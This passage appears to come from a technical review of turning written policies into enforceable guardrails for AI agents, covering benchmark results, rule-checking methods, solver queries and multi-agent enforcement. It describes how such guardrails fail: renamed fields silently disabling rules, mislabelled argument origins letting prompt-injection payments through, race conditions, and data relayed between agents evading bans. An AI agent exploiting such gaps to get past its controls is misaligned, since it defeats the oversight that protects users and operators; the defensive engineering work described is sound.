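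Only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules reached the engine, but defects explain little of the drop. Five extractions from one document yield many copies of the same rule, and the compiler merged 42 airline and 45 retail candidates as duplicates. Repetition also affects the defect rates, since the four self-blocking retail candidates could be one mistake that the model made four times. In a separate experiment that better shows what the checks prevent, Yu and colleagues froze a new set of candidates and compiled it with every check switched off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

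A stronger model didn't remove the problem. A frontier model proposed 91 airline rules, six of which referred to an argument the tool didn't have. One rule it produced required authentication in a domain with no authentication tool, so it would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools.

These checks confirm that a rule can operate, but not that it matches its clause. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks the flight-update tool for any basic-economy reservation, and the rule passed every check. But customers use the same tool to change cabin, and another clause lets basic-economy passengers upgrade if they keep their flights. In a sample of successful runs recorded without the engine, the rule would have refused 15 calls, all attempts to change only the cabin. Yu and colleagues count four of the 15 as false blocks.

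Engineers can find rules that run but block the wrong actions by replaying the compiled rules over recorded traces of the unrestricted agent, using only runs that the benchmark scored as successful. In one example, a telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. In the replay, this rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition blocked none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a phone line, so the engineers could remove it from the payment request tool and keep it on the line restoration tool.

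The replay flags any rule that refuses at least 90% of the calls to a given tool, and no airline or retail rule reached that threshold. The airline confirmation rule came close, refusing 5 of 6 new bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes, mostly because the agent had made a second change after a single confirmation. The refusal rate can't show whether those were false blocks, because that depends on how one reads the confirmation clause.

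### What the simulated agents did

Yu and colleagues then tested the rules in closed-loop runs on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They counted violations with a separate hand-written set of 16 airline and 11 retail rules to avoid scoring the engine with its own rules. Each condition had 250 airline runs and 456 retail runs.

| | Airline, prompt only | Airline, rules enforced | Retail, prompt only | Retail, rules enforced |
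|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls in violation | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Runs completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline agent made about a third as many changes once the engine was in place. The 2.6% covers only the calls that got through and excludes the 226 attempts the engine refused, so it would stay low even if the engine had stopped nearly all useful work. Yu and colleagues address this by reporting completion rates. The rise from 39.2% to 47.6% is within the range of chance, but the rise in runs completed without a violation is not.

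Completion is limited evidence of useful work, because an agent can complete some airline tasks by changing nothing. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, the model completed 117 of 250 runs under the rules but made only 28 changes in total, so at least 89 of the completed runs changed no booking. Doing nothing is correct when a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids. The higher completion rate is therefore mostly evidence that the engine prevents wrong changes, and weaker evidence that agents can still make the right ones.

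The comparison is cleaner in retail because the number of changes and the completion rate stayed about the same. Violations fell from 188 to 40, but if a single yes counts as approval for a batch of changes, the gain in runs completed without a violation almost disappears. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 broke clauses about where refunds go or exchanging an item for itself, neither of which the compiled rules include. The compiler had proposed rules from only 8 of the policy's 12 sections. The scoring rules also missed violations of these two clauses at first, so the measured violation rate under enforcement was 3.3% until an audit found the omission.

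On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules stopped every attack from reaching its goal. Without any attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks under the rules and 79.2% without them, though with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. The 70.8% may also overstate how well the agent performs under the rules, because Yu and colleagues reworded the banking policy after looking at the attack-free runs. The first version required a separate confirmation, which the benchmark's single-instruction tasks can't supply.

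Completion fell much further on AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks, from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules there allow only channels, people and links that the user has named, but much of the legitimate work involves ones the agent finds by reading. The agent completed more tasks (57.1%) under an earlier compilation because some of its rules never blocked a call. They read an argument called `recipient` on tools that have no such argument. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs under that compilation.

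Outsiders can compare each enforced rule with its source clause, but they can't repeat the translation from clause to rule. Yu and colleagues work for a company, Corners, which has published the enforced rules with their source clauses, the scoring rules, and the policies written for AgentDojo. It has withheld the compiler, the extraction prompt and the code that evaluates each condition.

### Who can judge a translation

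The fact that a rule compiles is weak evidence that it matches the written policy. In a test reported in *ActPlane*, a coding agent turned 607 written policies into rules that compiled, all but two at the first attempt, for about three cents each. In a separate step, two language-model agents checked all the rules for correctness, and people reviewed a random 100.

Human reviewers can compare a rule with its source sentence, but they may make the same mistake as the translator. The hand-written airline rules that Yu and colleagues used for scoring contain the same overreach on basic-economy tickets as the compiled rule, so the scoring could not reveal it. Even careful readers disagree about what kind of rule a sentence contains. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), two annotators independently classified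 714 sentences from software requirements documents as permissions, prohibitions and so on. Their agreement was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

Language models are unreliable at judging the same questions. Yu and colleagues had a frontier model review 160 state-changing calls, and it agreed with their scoring rules about half the time. They examined the causes of 77 disagreements over clauses that the scoring rules cover. In 30, the model was wrong about facts in the record, such as whether a booking was less than 24 hours old. The scoring rules were wrong in 3. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, including 24 about whether one confirmation covers a batch of calls.

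People also need time to review the rules before they take effect. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant that compiles its policy at the first turn of a conversation, so nobody has time to review the result. Under one clause of the policy, when the air conditioning goes on, the car should close all windows "if they are open more than 20%". The compiled rule closes only the windows that meet the condition, so a window open by 10% would stay open. But the clause could also mean that every window should close if any of them is open more than 20%.

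Writing test cases forces a decision on questions like these. A test for the airline clause might give the engine a conversation with two listed changes and one yes, and state whether it should allow the second change. Someone other than the translator needs to write the tests, ideally before seeing the rules. Zwerdling and colleagues' *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), as Yu and colleagues describe it, uses both model-derived and hand-written tests. Its generator rewrites its code until the code passes tests derived from a language model's examples, and 61 separate hand-written tests are then used to score the result. If the model that writes the examples misreads a clause, the code can pass the derived tests and still be wrong. Hand-written tests avoid that problem, but they cover only the situations their writers thought of.

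Back-translation requires less from the reviewer. A program or model turns each finished rule into plain language, and someone compares the result with the original. Habib and colleagues automated the comparison. A fixed template writes each rule as an English sentence, a language model judges whether the source sentence states it, and five simple checks look for known kinds of error. This flagged 10.5% of the sentences, about 75, for human review, including 26 of the 31 that the system had translated wrongly. The catch rate could be lower on documents that produce other kinds of error, because more than half of the 31 errors recorded a permission or duty as a fact about what belongs to what, and two of the five checks look for that mistake. In a related test, structural checks found only 11 of 120 deliberately inserted errors, in which a rule gave access to something broader than its sentence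 allowed, such as a patient's whole record where the sentence mentioned only an identifier.

Correct rules can still lose their conditions when they are exported to a policy engine. The engine that Habib and colleagues used can't evaluate conditions, so their standard export made 98 of 715 permissions unconditional. They recommend a stricter export that leaves those permissions out and passes them to the application to check. A reviewer who reads only the pre-export rules would miss the problem, because those rules still contain every condition.

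Experience with human languages suggests some caution about back-translation. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of translated operator manuals, cites earlier work in which a bad translation came back as perfect text. It also cites a study of 52 users in which back-translation raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. However, in another study it cites, physicians caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often with back-translation than with an automatic quality score. *claimcheck* (2026) points to a direct comparison on formal mathematical statements, where back-translation lost 0.65 to 0.85 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

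In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) add another step. They translate a statute into logic, translate the logic back into English, formalise that English again, and use a solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A mismatch shows that something changed along the way, but a match is weaker evidence because a model that misreads a sentence the same way twice will still produce equivalent versions.

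Translating a rule back into plain language may not reveal an ambiguity. "The agent must have the customer's confirmation before changing a booking" could describe a rule that requires a new confirmation for every change, or one that lets a single confirmation cover the whole list. Both match the airline's sentence, so a reviewer would approve either. The back-translation has to state whether a second change needs its own confirmation, and then someone with authority over the policy has to say whether that is what the airline wants.

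## Checking policy files before any agent runs

Static checks don't need agents, so they take little compute and can run every time someone edits a rule. The simplest checks cover only the file's structure. More thorough ones evaluate the rules on particular requests, and a solver can check every possible request at once. Mavračić's banking example for Policy Cards passes the simple checks, but a few test payments reveal gaps in it.

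### Structure and lint

Schema validation compares a file with a template and reports missing sections, unknown fields and values of the wrong type. Lint rules check how values relate to each other. The validator for Policy Cards does both. Among other things, it requires:

- identifiers and dates in the correct format;
- an end date no earlier than the start date;
- a log retention period at least as long as the interval between reviews;
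- evidence fields that match across the card's sections;
- at least one event that counts as an automatic failure;
- at least one code for each of three outside frameworks, including the EU AI Act.

The banking card governs an agent that starts payments for a bank's customers. It requires logs to be kept for 90 days and sets a review every 14 days, so it passes the retention rule. The rule is useful because an auditor can't use a log that staff deleted before the review.

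The framework codes are much weaker evidence. `EUAA-Art72` stands for the EU AI Act's article on monitoring a system after its release. The validator checks that the card contains a code of this kind, but a bank could type it in without monitoring anything. The listed checks also don't test whether a number is sensible, such as whether a bank should accept the banking card's target for policy violations of 1% of payment attempts over 30 days.

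The validator also doesn't interpret the rules' conditions, which the schema treats as plain strings. Mavračić describes the example cards as both valid and semantically consistent, but testing their consistency requires evaluating the conditions on actual payments.

### Three banking rules, tested by hand

The paper prints three rules for the payments agent:

- **Allow** a payment if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device's trust level is at least 0.5, there is no sanctions hit, the amount is at most 2,000, and the customer has paid this payee before.
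- **Escalate** it for approval if the risk score is 0.70 or more, the payee is new and the amount is at least 1,000, device trust is below 0.5, the customer's location doesn't match, or the payee's screening score is at least 0.6 but below 0.8. Any one of these is enough.
- **Deny** it if the customer hasn't passed identity checks, there is a sanctions hit, the receiving account has a mule flag (a sign that criminals use it to move stolen money), or a tamper check has failed. Again, one is enough.

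The table applies them to seven payments. Any fact that a row doesn't mention is unremarkable.

| Payment | Allow | Escalate | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to a known payee | Yes | No | No |
| 1,500 to a new payee | No | Yes | No |
| 5,000 to a known payee | No | No | No |
| 500 to a new payee | No | No | No |
| 500 to a known payee, location mismatch | Yes | Yes | No |
| 500 to a known payee, mule flag | Yes | No | Yes |
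| 500 to a known payee, screening score 0.9 | Yes | No | No |

Two ordinary payments match no rule, so they get the default decision, which the paper doesn't specify. If the default is to deny, a customer can't send 500 to a new payee but can send 1,500 with a supervisor's approval. If the default is to allow, 5,000 leaves the account without review while 1,500 to a new payee needs approval. A bank is unlikely to want either result.

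Mavračić presents these as selected rules, and the complete card, available in a public repository, may include others that cover the gaps. But adding rules can't remove the overlaps. A payment that matches both an allow rule and an escalate rule will still match both, so the engine needs an order of precedence.

Engines differ on that order. Stripe, a payments company whose customers can write their own fraud rules, evaluates allow rules before block and review rules, and a payment that matches an allow rule skips the other two. Applying the card exactly as written, an engine using Stripe's order would let the payment to the suspected mule account go through, while Cedar would refuse it because a `forbid` overrides any `permit`.

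In the last row, a payment with a screening score of 0.7 goes for approval, but one with a score of 0.9 passes. The card's risk detectors treat scores between 0.6 and 0.8 as a "soft match" with a sanctions list. Mavračić may expect other software to report anything higher as a sanctions hit, but none of the printed rules ensures that it does.

### Checking rules against the tools

Type checking checks the rules against definitions of the tools and of the fields the engine will receive. It catches rules that name a nonexistent tool or field and rules that compare a number with text. It is mainly useful for catching failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. It would probably find nothing wrong with the banking rules, since gaps and overlaps aren't type errors.

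Suppose a payment tool takes the receiving account as an argument called `recipient`, and a rule denies payments when that account is on a blocked list. A developer then renames the argument `payee_account` but doesn't update the policy. The rule now reads a field that doesn't exist, so it never fires in Rego or Cedar, just like the ban on outside email when `confidential_read` was missing. Payments to blocked accounts can go out without anything crashing, and the log shows them as normal permitted payments.

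The failure can even look like an improvement, as it did in Yu and colleagues' workplace-messaging tests. If the policy instead allows only payments whose `recipient` is on a verified list, the renamed argument blocks every payment, and someone will soon report the problem.

Cedar's validator can catch the mistake before release by comparing each field in a rule with a schema. Open Policy Agent can do the same for Rego if engineers supply a schema for the input. But if a field is renamed and nobody updates the schema, the policy and schema both still use the old name, and the check passes. Mondl and colleagues generate their Cedar schema from the tool definitions, which avoids this problem as long as every build regenerates the schema.

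Optional fields need more care. Cedar's validator requires a rule to confirm that an optional field exists before reading it, and an engineer might satisfy the validator like this:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when {
    context has recipient &&
    context.blocked_accounts.contains(context.recipient)
};
```

This version produces no error, but it still lets the payment through when the field is missing. The next version blocks it:

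```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
unless {
    context has recipient &&
    !context.blocked_accounts.contains(context.recipient)
};
```

Both rules pass the validator. They give the same decision whenever `recipient` is present, so an engineer who tests only complete requests won't see that they differ when it is missing.

### Unit tests, coverage and mutation

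A unit test gives the engine one request and compares the decision with the expected one. To test the banking rules, assume that the strictest matching rule wins and that the engine denies payments that match nothing. A small suite might contain three tests:

1. The engine allows 500 to a known payee.
2. It escalates the same payment if the risk score is 0.9.
3. It denies the same payment if the customer has failed identity checks.

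All three pass. Each rule applies in at least one test, so a tool that measures coverage by rule would report 100%. But the allow rule has six conditions, the escalate rule five and the deny rule four, and the tests exercise few of those conditions separately.

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects errors in a policy. A program makes a small change to the policy, such as deleting a condition, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they can't detect that error. Deleting each of the fifteen conditions in turn gives fifteen altered policies, and the three tests catch only the one that no longer escalates high risk scores. They miss the deletion of the identity condition from the deny rule because the test payment then matches no rule and the engine denies it by default, so the test still passes.

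Four of the fifteen deletions change no decision, so no test could catch them. They remove the allow rule's conditions on identity, risk, device trust and sanctions, which repeat conditions in stricter rules that override the allow rule. The suite also misses ten deletions that do change decisions.

A fuller suite could have the clean payment and eleven variations, with at least one for every condition. It would catch nine of the eleven detectable deletions. It would miss the two that remove the identity and sanctions conditions from the deny rule, so it would need more tests. For example, a payment with failed identity checks and a high risk score should be refused, but without the identity condition it goes to a supervisor, who might approve it. This case is important to test because the card lists a transfer without identity checks among its automatic failures.

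Two of the eleven variations fall into gaps in the printed rules: a payment of 5,000 to a known payee and a payment of 500 to a new one. Coverage can't reveal a missing rule directly, but here the tester has to write down an expected decision for both payments. The policy's owner has to make those decisions, because a tester who copies the engine's current output will turn the gap into a requirement.

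*ToolGuardian* reports an experiment much like a mutation test. Its policy, written in ordinary Python, gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios. The experimenters then removed the rules about combinations of tool calls. The policy still handled all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but in four of the eight multi-step scenarios it allowed a workflow it should have blocked. A test suite made only of single calls would have missed the change. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a GitHub project. Each tool is acceptable alone, but together they could send the records to an outside service.

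*ToolGuardian* recommends rule-coverage tests, mutation tests and formal safety properties for critical rules. It also recommends independently written scenarios, because its own were designed together with the rules. The paper acknowledges that its perfect score therefore shows that the implementation matches its specification, but that the score is little evidence of how much of a real deployment the policy covers.

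### Asking a solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. It can therefore search for a bad request that no tester thought of.

Let A(p), E(p) and D(p) mean that payment p matches the allow, escalate and deny rules. To find gaps, an engineer asks for a payment that matches none of them:

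∃p. ¬A(p) ∧ ¬E(p) ∧ ¬D(p)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The solver might return a payment of 2,001 to a known payee. The engineer can exclude that kind of payment and run the solver again. Working through the formula by hand shows that only two kinds of payment are unmatched: non-suspicious payments above 2,000 to a known payee and non-suspicious payments below 1,000 to a new payee. Once the bank has written rules for both, the solver will report that no solution exists, which establishes that every payment matches a rule in a way that no number of passed tests could.

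A similar query finds conflicts, with ∨ meaning "or":

∃p. A(p) ∧ (E(p) ∨ D(p))

Every solution has a location mismatch, a screening score from 0.6 up to 0.8, a mule flag or a failed tamper check. The allow rule doesn't check for any of these, so it can't exclude them. The bank can either add these checks to the allow rule or choose an engine in which the stricter rules take precedence.

The rules printed for Mavračić's clinical triage assistant have the same kinds of error. The assistant may propose a routine recommendation if the patient's risk level is below 0.6 and some other conditions hold. The escalation rule covers red-flag symptoms, low confidence, missing vital signs, and chest pain in patients aged 65 or over, but not a high risk level. A 40-year-old with a risk level of 0.9, complete vital signs, high confidence and no red flag matches no printed rule, although the card's stated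 purpose is to defer to humans in high-risk cases. A 70-year-old with chest pain and a low risk level matches both the allow rule and the escalation rule. The card separately requires clinicians to review cases, which may limit the harm, but querying the rules before release would have found both problems.

Engineers also have to add constraints that limit the solver to possible inputs. Otherwise, it may return a payment of minus 40 or a screening score of 7. But a wrong constraint can hide a real problem. Suppose engineers search for an allowed payment with a screening score of at least 0.6, and the solver returns one with a score of 0.8 or more. If they then add the assumption that such a score always comes with a sanctions hit, the solver no longer returns that counterexample. The result now depends on how reliably the software reports sanctions hits.

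Queries about a single request can't find problems that develop over several requests. A customer's agent could send 5,000 to a known payee as two payments of 2,000 and one of 1,000, and the allow rule would accept each one. The card has a detector for bursts of payments, but it triggers only when there are more than three in an hour, and the printed rules don't use it. To find this problem, the engineers would have to include the payment history in both the policy and the query.

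### Comparing two versions

When someone edits a policy, a text comparison shows which lines changed, but not which decisions changed. A solver can answer the more useful question. Let O(p) mean that the old file permits payment p without approval, and N(p) that the new one does. The query for newly permitted payments is:

∃p. N(p) ∧ ¬O(p)

Suppose the bank wants to let customers make small payments to new payees, so an engineer deletes the allow rule's condition that the customer has paid this payee before. If the strictest rule takes precedence, the solver finds only payments to new payees that are below 1,000 and have no other problems, as the bank intended. Larger payments to new payees still go to a supervisor.

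If the engine evaluates allow rules first, as Stripe's does, the same edit has a different effect, even though the text comparison is identical. The solver would also find payments of 1,000 to 2,000 to new payees, which previously needed approval, and payments to new payees with a mule flag, which the old version denied.

Engineers can also reverse the query to find requests that the old version permitted and the new one doesn't, which may be false blocks. Neither query finds errors that both versions contain, so a clean comparison is evidence only about the edit.

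*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, Progent, that represents an agent's permissions as rules over tool names and arguments. A solver determines whether each update to the rules narrows or expands the set of permitted calls. A release pipeline could automatically approve updates that only narrow permissions and send the rest to a reviewer, though narrowing can still break legitimate work.

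### What Cedar's proofs cover

These queries work best when the policy language translates exactly into logic. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language designed for this. It has no loops, and its designers chose the other features so that a solver's result for a policy would match what the engine does. Rego is more general, and some of its built-in functions can contact outside services during an evaluation, which makes a complete translation much harder.

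The Cedar team also wrote a model of the language in Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs. They proved, for example, that a matching `forbid` always denies the request and that no request succeeds without a matching `permit`. They also proved that a policy accepted by the validator won't cause most kinds of error during evaluation, provided that requests follow the schema. The production engine is a separate program written in Rust. The team compares its answers with those of the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs. This is strong testing, but it doesn't prove that the Rust code is correct. Cedar's developers have since released open-source analysis tools that can compare two sets of policies.

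All of this is good reason to trust the engine, but it doesn't make a particular policy correct. Cedar's proofs would all still hold if a bank left the condition about mule accounts out of its policy. And if someone renames a tool's argument without updating the schema, requests no longer follow the schema, so the guarantee about errors doesn't apply.

### Rules and contracts that a model wrote

Zhang and colleagues apply a solver to rules that a language model has proposed. Their rules don't evaluate the raw tool call. They evaluate a record with a fixed set of possible values, such as whether the action sends data outside, whether the user's task permits it, and where each argument came from. Before release, the solver Z3 looks for a record on which the policy breaks a predefined safety assertion:

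∃r, v. Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬S(r, v)

Here r is a record and v is a decision. Domain(r) means r is possible, P(r, v) means the policy gives decision v for r, and S(r, v) means v satisfies the assertion for r. If Z3 finds a solution, the model has to revise the policy. The policy is ready for release only when none of the queries has a solution and an administrator has reviewed the rules.

Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting policies with four models on held-out parts of two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 3.1% to 6.9% of runs without a defence and in none with the policy. On AgentDyn, whose tasks require agents to act on information from outsiders, attacks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of runs without a defence and in 0.4% to 0.7% with the policy, which is one or two successful attacks in 280 runs.

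Those few attacks got past a policy that had passed every query, which could happen in at least two ways. The assertions may not have covered the attack, or the record may have been wrong. At run time, a language model fills in part of the record, including the origin of each argument. If the model labels a fraudster's account number as supplied by the user, the rules will permit the payment. The proof remains valid because it doesn't cover how the model fills in records. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the model and limit it by having the model choose from a short list of labels instead of deciding whether to permit the action.

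Safety assertions also can't show that a policy is usable, since a policy that denies everything satisfies all of them. A policy built for AgentDojo stopped every attack when Zhang and colleagues moved it to AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its ordinary tasks. It completed 60.0% with a policy built for AgentDyn and 76.7% with none. Engineers can guard against this by checking that the solver can find at least one permitted request for each job the agent is supposed to do. Zhang and colleagues instead look for excessive restrictions in recorded runs of legitimate tasks.

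Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go further and have a language model write both the policy and the standard it must meet. The process has four stages:

1. The model turns a safety request into a Python function and a contract. The contract's preconditions state what must be true before the function runs, and its postconditions state what must be true afterwards.
2. The model lists ambiguities in the request for the user to resolve. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself.
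3. The model generates unit tests and revises the function until they pass.
4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the contract. If it fails, its error report goes back to the model.

Both the tests and the proof allow a limited number of attempts, so a release pipeline has to reject any function whose proof never succeeded.

A proof shows only that the code satisfies its contract, so it can miss errors in a machine-written contract. For example, if a rule forbids an agent from sending email outside the company, the postcondition should state that the function permits an email only if every recipient has a company address. If the model writes "at least one recipient" instead and makes the same mistake in the function, Nagini will prove the function correct, and an email addressed to a colleague and a competitor will go out. The unit tests may not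 catch the error either, because the same model wrote them and may have misread the rule in the same way. Miculicich and colleagues state that the soundness of the verification depends on the user checking that the constraints express what they intended. This is the same task as reviewing translated rules, except that the contract is in formal notation.

The *VeriGuard* experiments don't isolate what the formal proof contributes. In tests with one model, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on average without a defence and 9.97% with only the generated policy. The stages between policy generation and the proof reduced the rate to zero, so the proof had no attacks left to prevent. A language model that judged compliance directly also stopped every attack, but it interfered more with legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 40.2% of their tasks under this judge and 63.3% under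 *VeriGuard*.

Even with the full process, between 5% and 9% of *VeriGuard*'s denials on the Mind2Web-SC benchmark were mistaken, depending on the model. The benchmark's rules bar certain users from certain actions on the web.

The function's inputs can also be wrong. As in Zhang and colleagues' system, a language model supplies some of the facts at run time, here by extracting the function's arguments from text. Miculicich and colleagues include an example of this step in their instructions to the policy-writing model. The text asks for an email to alex@example.com and to someone called Dona Jhonson, and the extracted recipients include dona@example.com, an address that is not in the text. If example.com were the company's domain, a correctly proved function would approve the email even if the agent was about to send it to Dona's personal account.

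## Rules for several agents acting together

A company can check each agent's rules with a solver and still lose money through the agents' combined actions. Suppose it runs one payments agent for each of its offices in Paris, Rome and Oslo. Each agent may send up to 2,000 per payment, and an alarm sounds if any one agent makes more than three payments in an hour. A fraudster on the list of verified payees sends invoices to all three offices, and each agent makes three payments of 1,900. Together, the agents send 17,100 to one account within an hour, but no rule fires because every payment is under the limit and no agent makes more than three.

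The company's written policy requires a person's approval before more than 6,000 goes to one payee in an hour. Let τᵢ be the trace of agent i, Pᵢ its rules, τ the combined trace of all the agents, and G the company's policy. With ⊨ meaning "satisfies", the failure is:

τᵢ ⊨ Pᵢ for every agent i, but τ ⊭ G

The Paris agent's trace is the same whether or not the Rome and Oslo agents have paid the account, so a rule that checks only that trace must give the same result in both cases. Such a rule can keep the group's total spending under 6,000 only if it treats the other agents as having already spent as much as their own rules permit.

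### One limit for several agents

Giving each office a limit of 2,000 per payee per hour would work on that assumption. The total could never exceed 6,000, and the three policy engines wouldn't have to communicate. But the Paris agent couldn't make a second payment of 1,900 even when Rome and Oslo had paid nothing, and someone would have to divide the limit again whenever the company added an agent.

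A shared counter avoids those false blocks. Before each payment, the enforcement point reads the total sent to the payee in the past hour, and the rule stops any payment that would take the total above 6,000. If the nine payments arrive one after another, the first three go out, totaling 5,700. The fourth would bring the total to 7,600, so it waits for a person.

The counter fails when payments arrive together. Suppose it stands at 3,800 when the Paris and Rome agents each propose another 1,900:

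| Step | Paris | Rome | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 3,800 | Reads 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 2 | Computes 5,700, allows | Computes 5,700, allows | 3,800 |
| 3 | Writes 5,700 | | 5,700 |
| 4 | | Writes 5,700 | 5,700 |

The company has now sent 7,600, but the counter shows 5,700 because Rome's update replaced Paris's. Programmers call this a race condition. If all nine checks read the counter before any of them updates it, every payment passes and the company sends the full 17,100, just as it did without a counter. The error won't appear in a test that sends the requests one at a time.

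The repair is an *atomic* reservation, which joins the check and the update into one operation that nothing can interrupt. For a payment x, a running total c and a limit L:

if c + x ≤ L, set c to c + x and allow; otherwise refuse

The database finishes this operation for Paris before it starts on Rome's request. Paris reserves 1,900, bringing the total to 5,700. Rome's request would bring it to 7,600, so the database rejects it.

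The system reserves the amount before any money moves, so it needs a rule for payments that don't complete. If the bank rejects the payment, the system can release the 1,900. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the bank paid, the amount should stay reserved until the bank's records show what happened, because releasing it on a timer could let the agents exceed the limit. The counter also shouldn't reset on the hour, because that would let 5,700 go out at 10:59 and another 5,700 at 11:01.

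Rego, Cedar and the Agent Control Specification keep no state between calls, so the reservation has to happen outside the engine. Putting the current total in the engine's input isn't enough, because the total can change while the engine evaluates the request. The enforcement point should reserve the amount after the engine allows the payment and before the payment goes out, and block the payment if the reservation fails. Kaptein and colleagues' definition of a policy includes a record, Σ, that all the organisation's agents share. Σ holds the information a group limit needs, but the same race can occur unless the engine reads and updates Σ in one step.

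Agents can also stay within their individual caps and together request more than the group has. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a simulation in which four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, with each request capped at 30. When all four requested the cap, for a total of 120 units, the simulation scaled every share down.

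The experiment tested whether knowing the cap changed agents' requests. Among agents that needed less than the cap of 30 and aimed to maximise the group's total benefit, 16 of 256 requests were for exactly 30 when the agents could see the cap, compared with 2 of 256 when they couldn't. With a selfish goal, the counts were 7 and 0. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the count to zero for both goals. A denial message that states how much of a payments agent's limit remains might have a similar effect to showing the cap, though the experiment didn't test this.

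Giving every agent the group's goal is also a poor substitute for a shared limit. With no cap, one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, used the capacity less efficiently when told to maximise the total benefit (0.825, against 0.997 with a selfish goal). Some of its agents had requested enough to cover everyone's needs. Abdullah X found this after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a later study.

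### Restricted data that another agent relays

The ban on outside email after a confidential read has a similar gap. Suppose a research agent may open confidential files but has no email tool. It sends a summary to a correspondence agent, which may email outsiders and has never opened a confidential file. The `confidential_read` flag is true only in the research agent's session, so the ban doesn't stop the correspondence agent from emailing the summary to outsiders.

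*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system first called PCAS and later renamed FORGE. FORGE keeps one graph of events for the whole group of agents. Each message, proposed tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge runs from one event to another if the first informed the second. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE can trace the edges back to everything that led to it, including events in other agents' conversations. Palumbo and colleagues call this part of the graph the action's *backward slice*.

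The rules are in a language derived from Datalog, in which each rule derives new facts from existing ones. The email ban might look like this, with `:-` meaning "if":

```
Tainted(m) :- ConfidentialRead(m).
Tainted(n) :- Tainted(m), Edge(m, n).

Denied(a) :-
    Actions(a),
    is_tool(a, "send_email"),
    is_external(tool_arg_string(a, "to")),
    Current(n),
    Tainted(n).
```

A confidential read taints its own node, and the taint passes along every edge. The rule for passing it on is recursive, so it works however many agents handle the material. The research agent's summary carries the taint into the correspondence agent's conversation, and the last rule then blocks the email. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Cedar can't follow such paths. They say Rego can test whether a path exists but doesn't let policy writers define their own recursive rules.

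A reference monitor enforces the rules. It authenticates the agent that proposes an action and requests a decision from the policy engine. The engine permits the action only if it matches an allow rule and no deny rule. If the engine denies the action, the monitor returns the reason to the agent and can suggest a step that would satisfy the rule.

The taint can spread too far. FORGE usually links an action to the latest message in the agent's conversation, and through that message to everything earlier. One confidential summary would block all of a correspondence agent's outside email for the rest of that conversation. A session-long flag does the same, but the graph also extends the block to every agent the tainted one writes to. Using separate conversations for separate tasks would reduce the problem, as would rules that clear the taint at chosen points, which the language allows.

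The graph doesn't solve the problem in the payments example either. Palumbo and colleagues define a decision as depending on the action's backward slice. If the three offices' agents never exchange messages, the slice for a Rome payment doesn't include the Paris payments. The language supports sums, so an engineer could write a rule that adds up every payment in the graph. But Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that limits over a rolling time window need error-prone manual bookkeeping, and that concurrent activity can leave the graph incomplete. The payments would still need an atomic reservation.

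Palumbo and colleagues also demonstrate rules about what one agent may tell another. They split a personal assistant into four agents, which deal with the user's private life, manager, project team and outside client. When the manager's agent asks whether the user, Alex, is free this week, the private agent's first answer mentions doctor's appointments and stress over a failed pitch. Under one rule, a language model checks the text for personal reasons like these, and the monitor blocks the answer. The private agent tries again, seeing only its rejected answer and the objection, and gives just the times.

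A separate list controls which agents each agent may question. The client's agent may not question the private agent, but it may question the project agent, which may question the private agent. With the list alone, details of Alex's private life could still reach the client through the project agent, so Alex's privacy depends on the checks on each answer. One of these checks is a language model's judgement, and Palumbo and colleagues accept that a single miss would breach privacy. They don't know how often this check fails under attack.

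Another rule withholds project data from the client until a vice-president approves sharing it. The check uses no language model, but the printed version doesn't specify which data the approval covers, so approval for one document might release another.

### What the FORGE case studies measured

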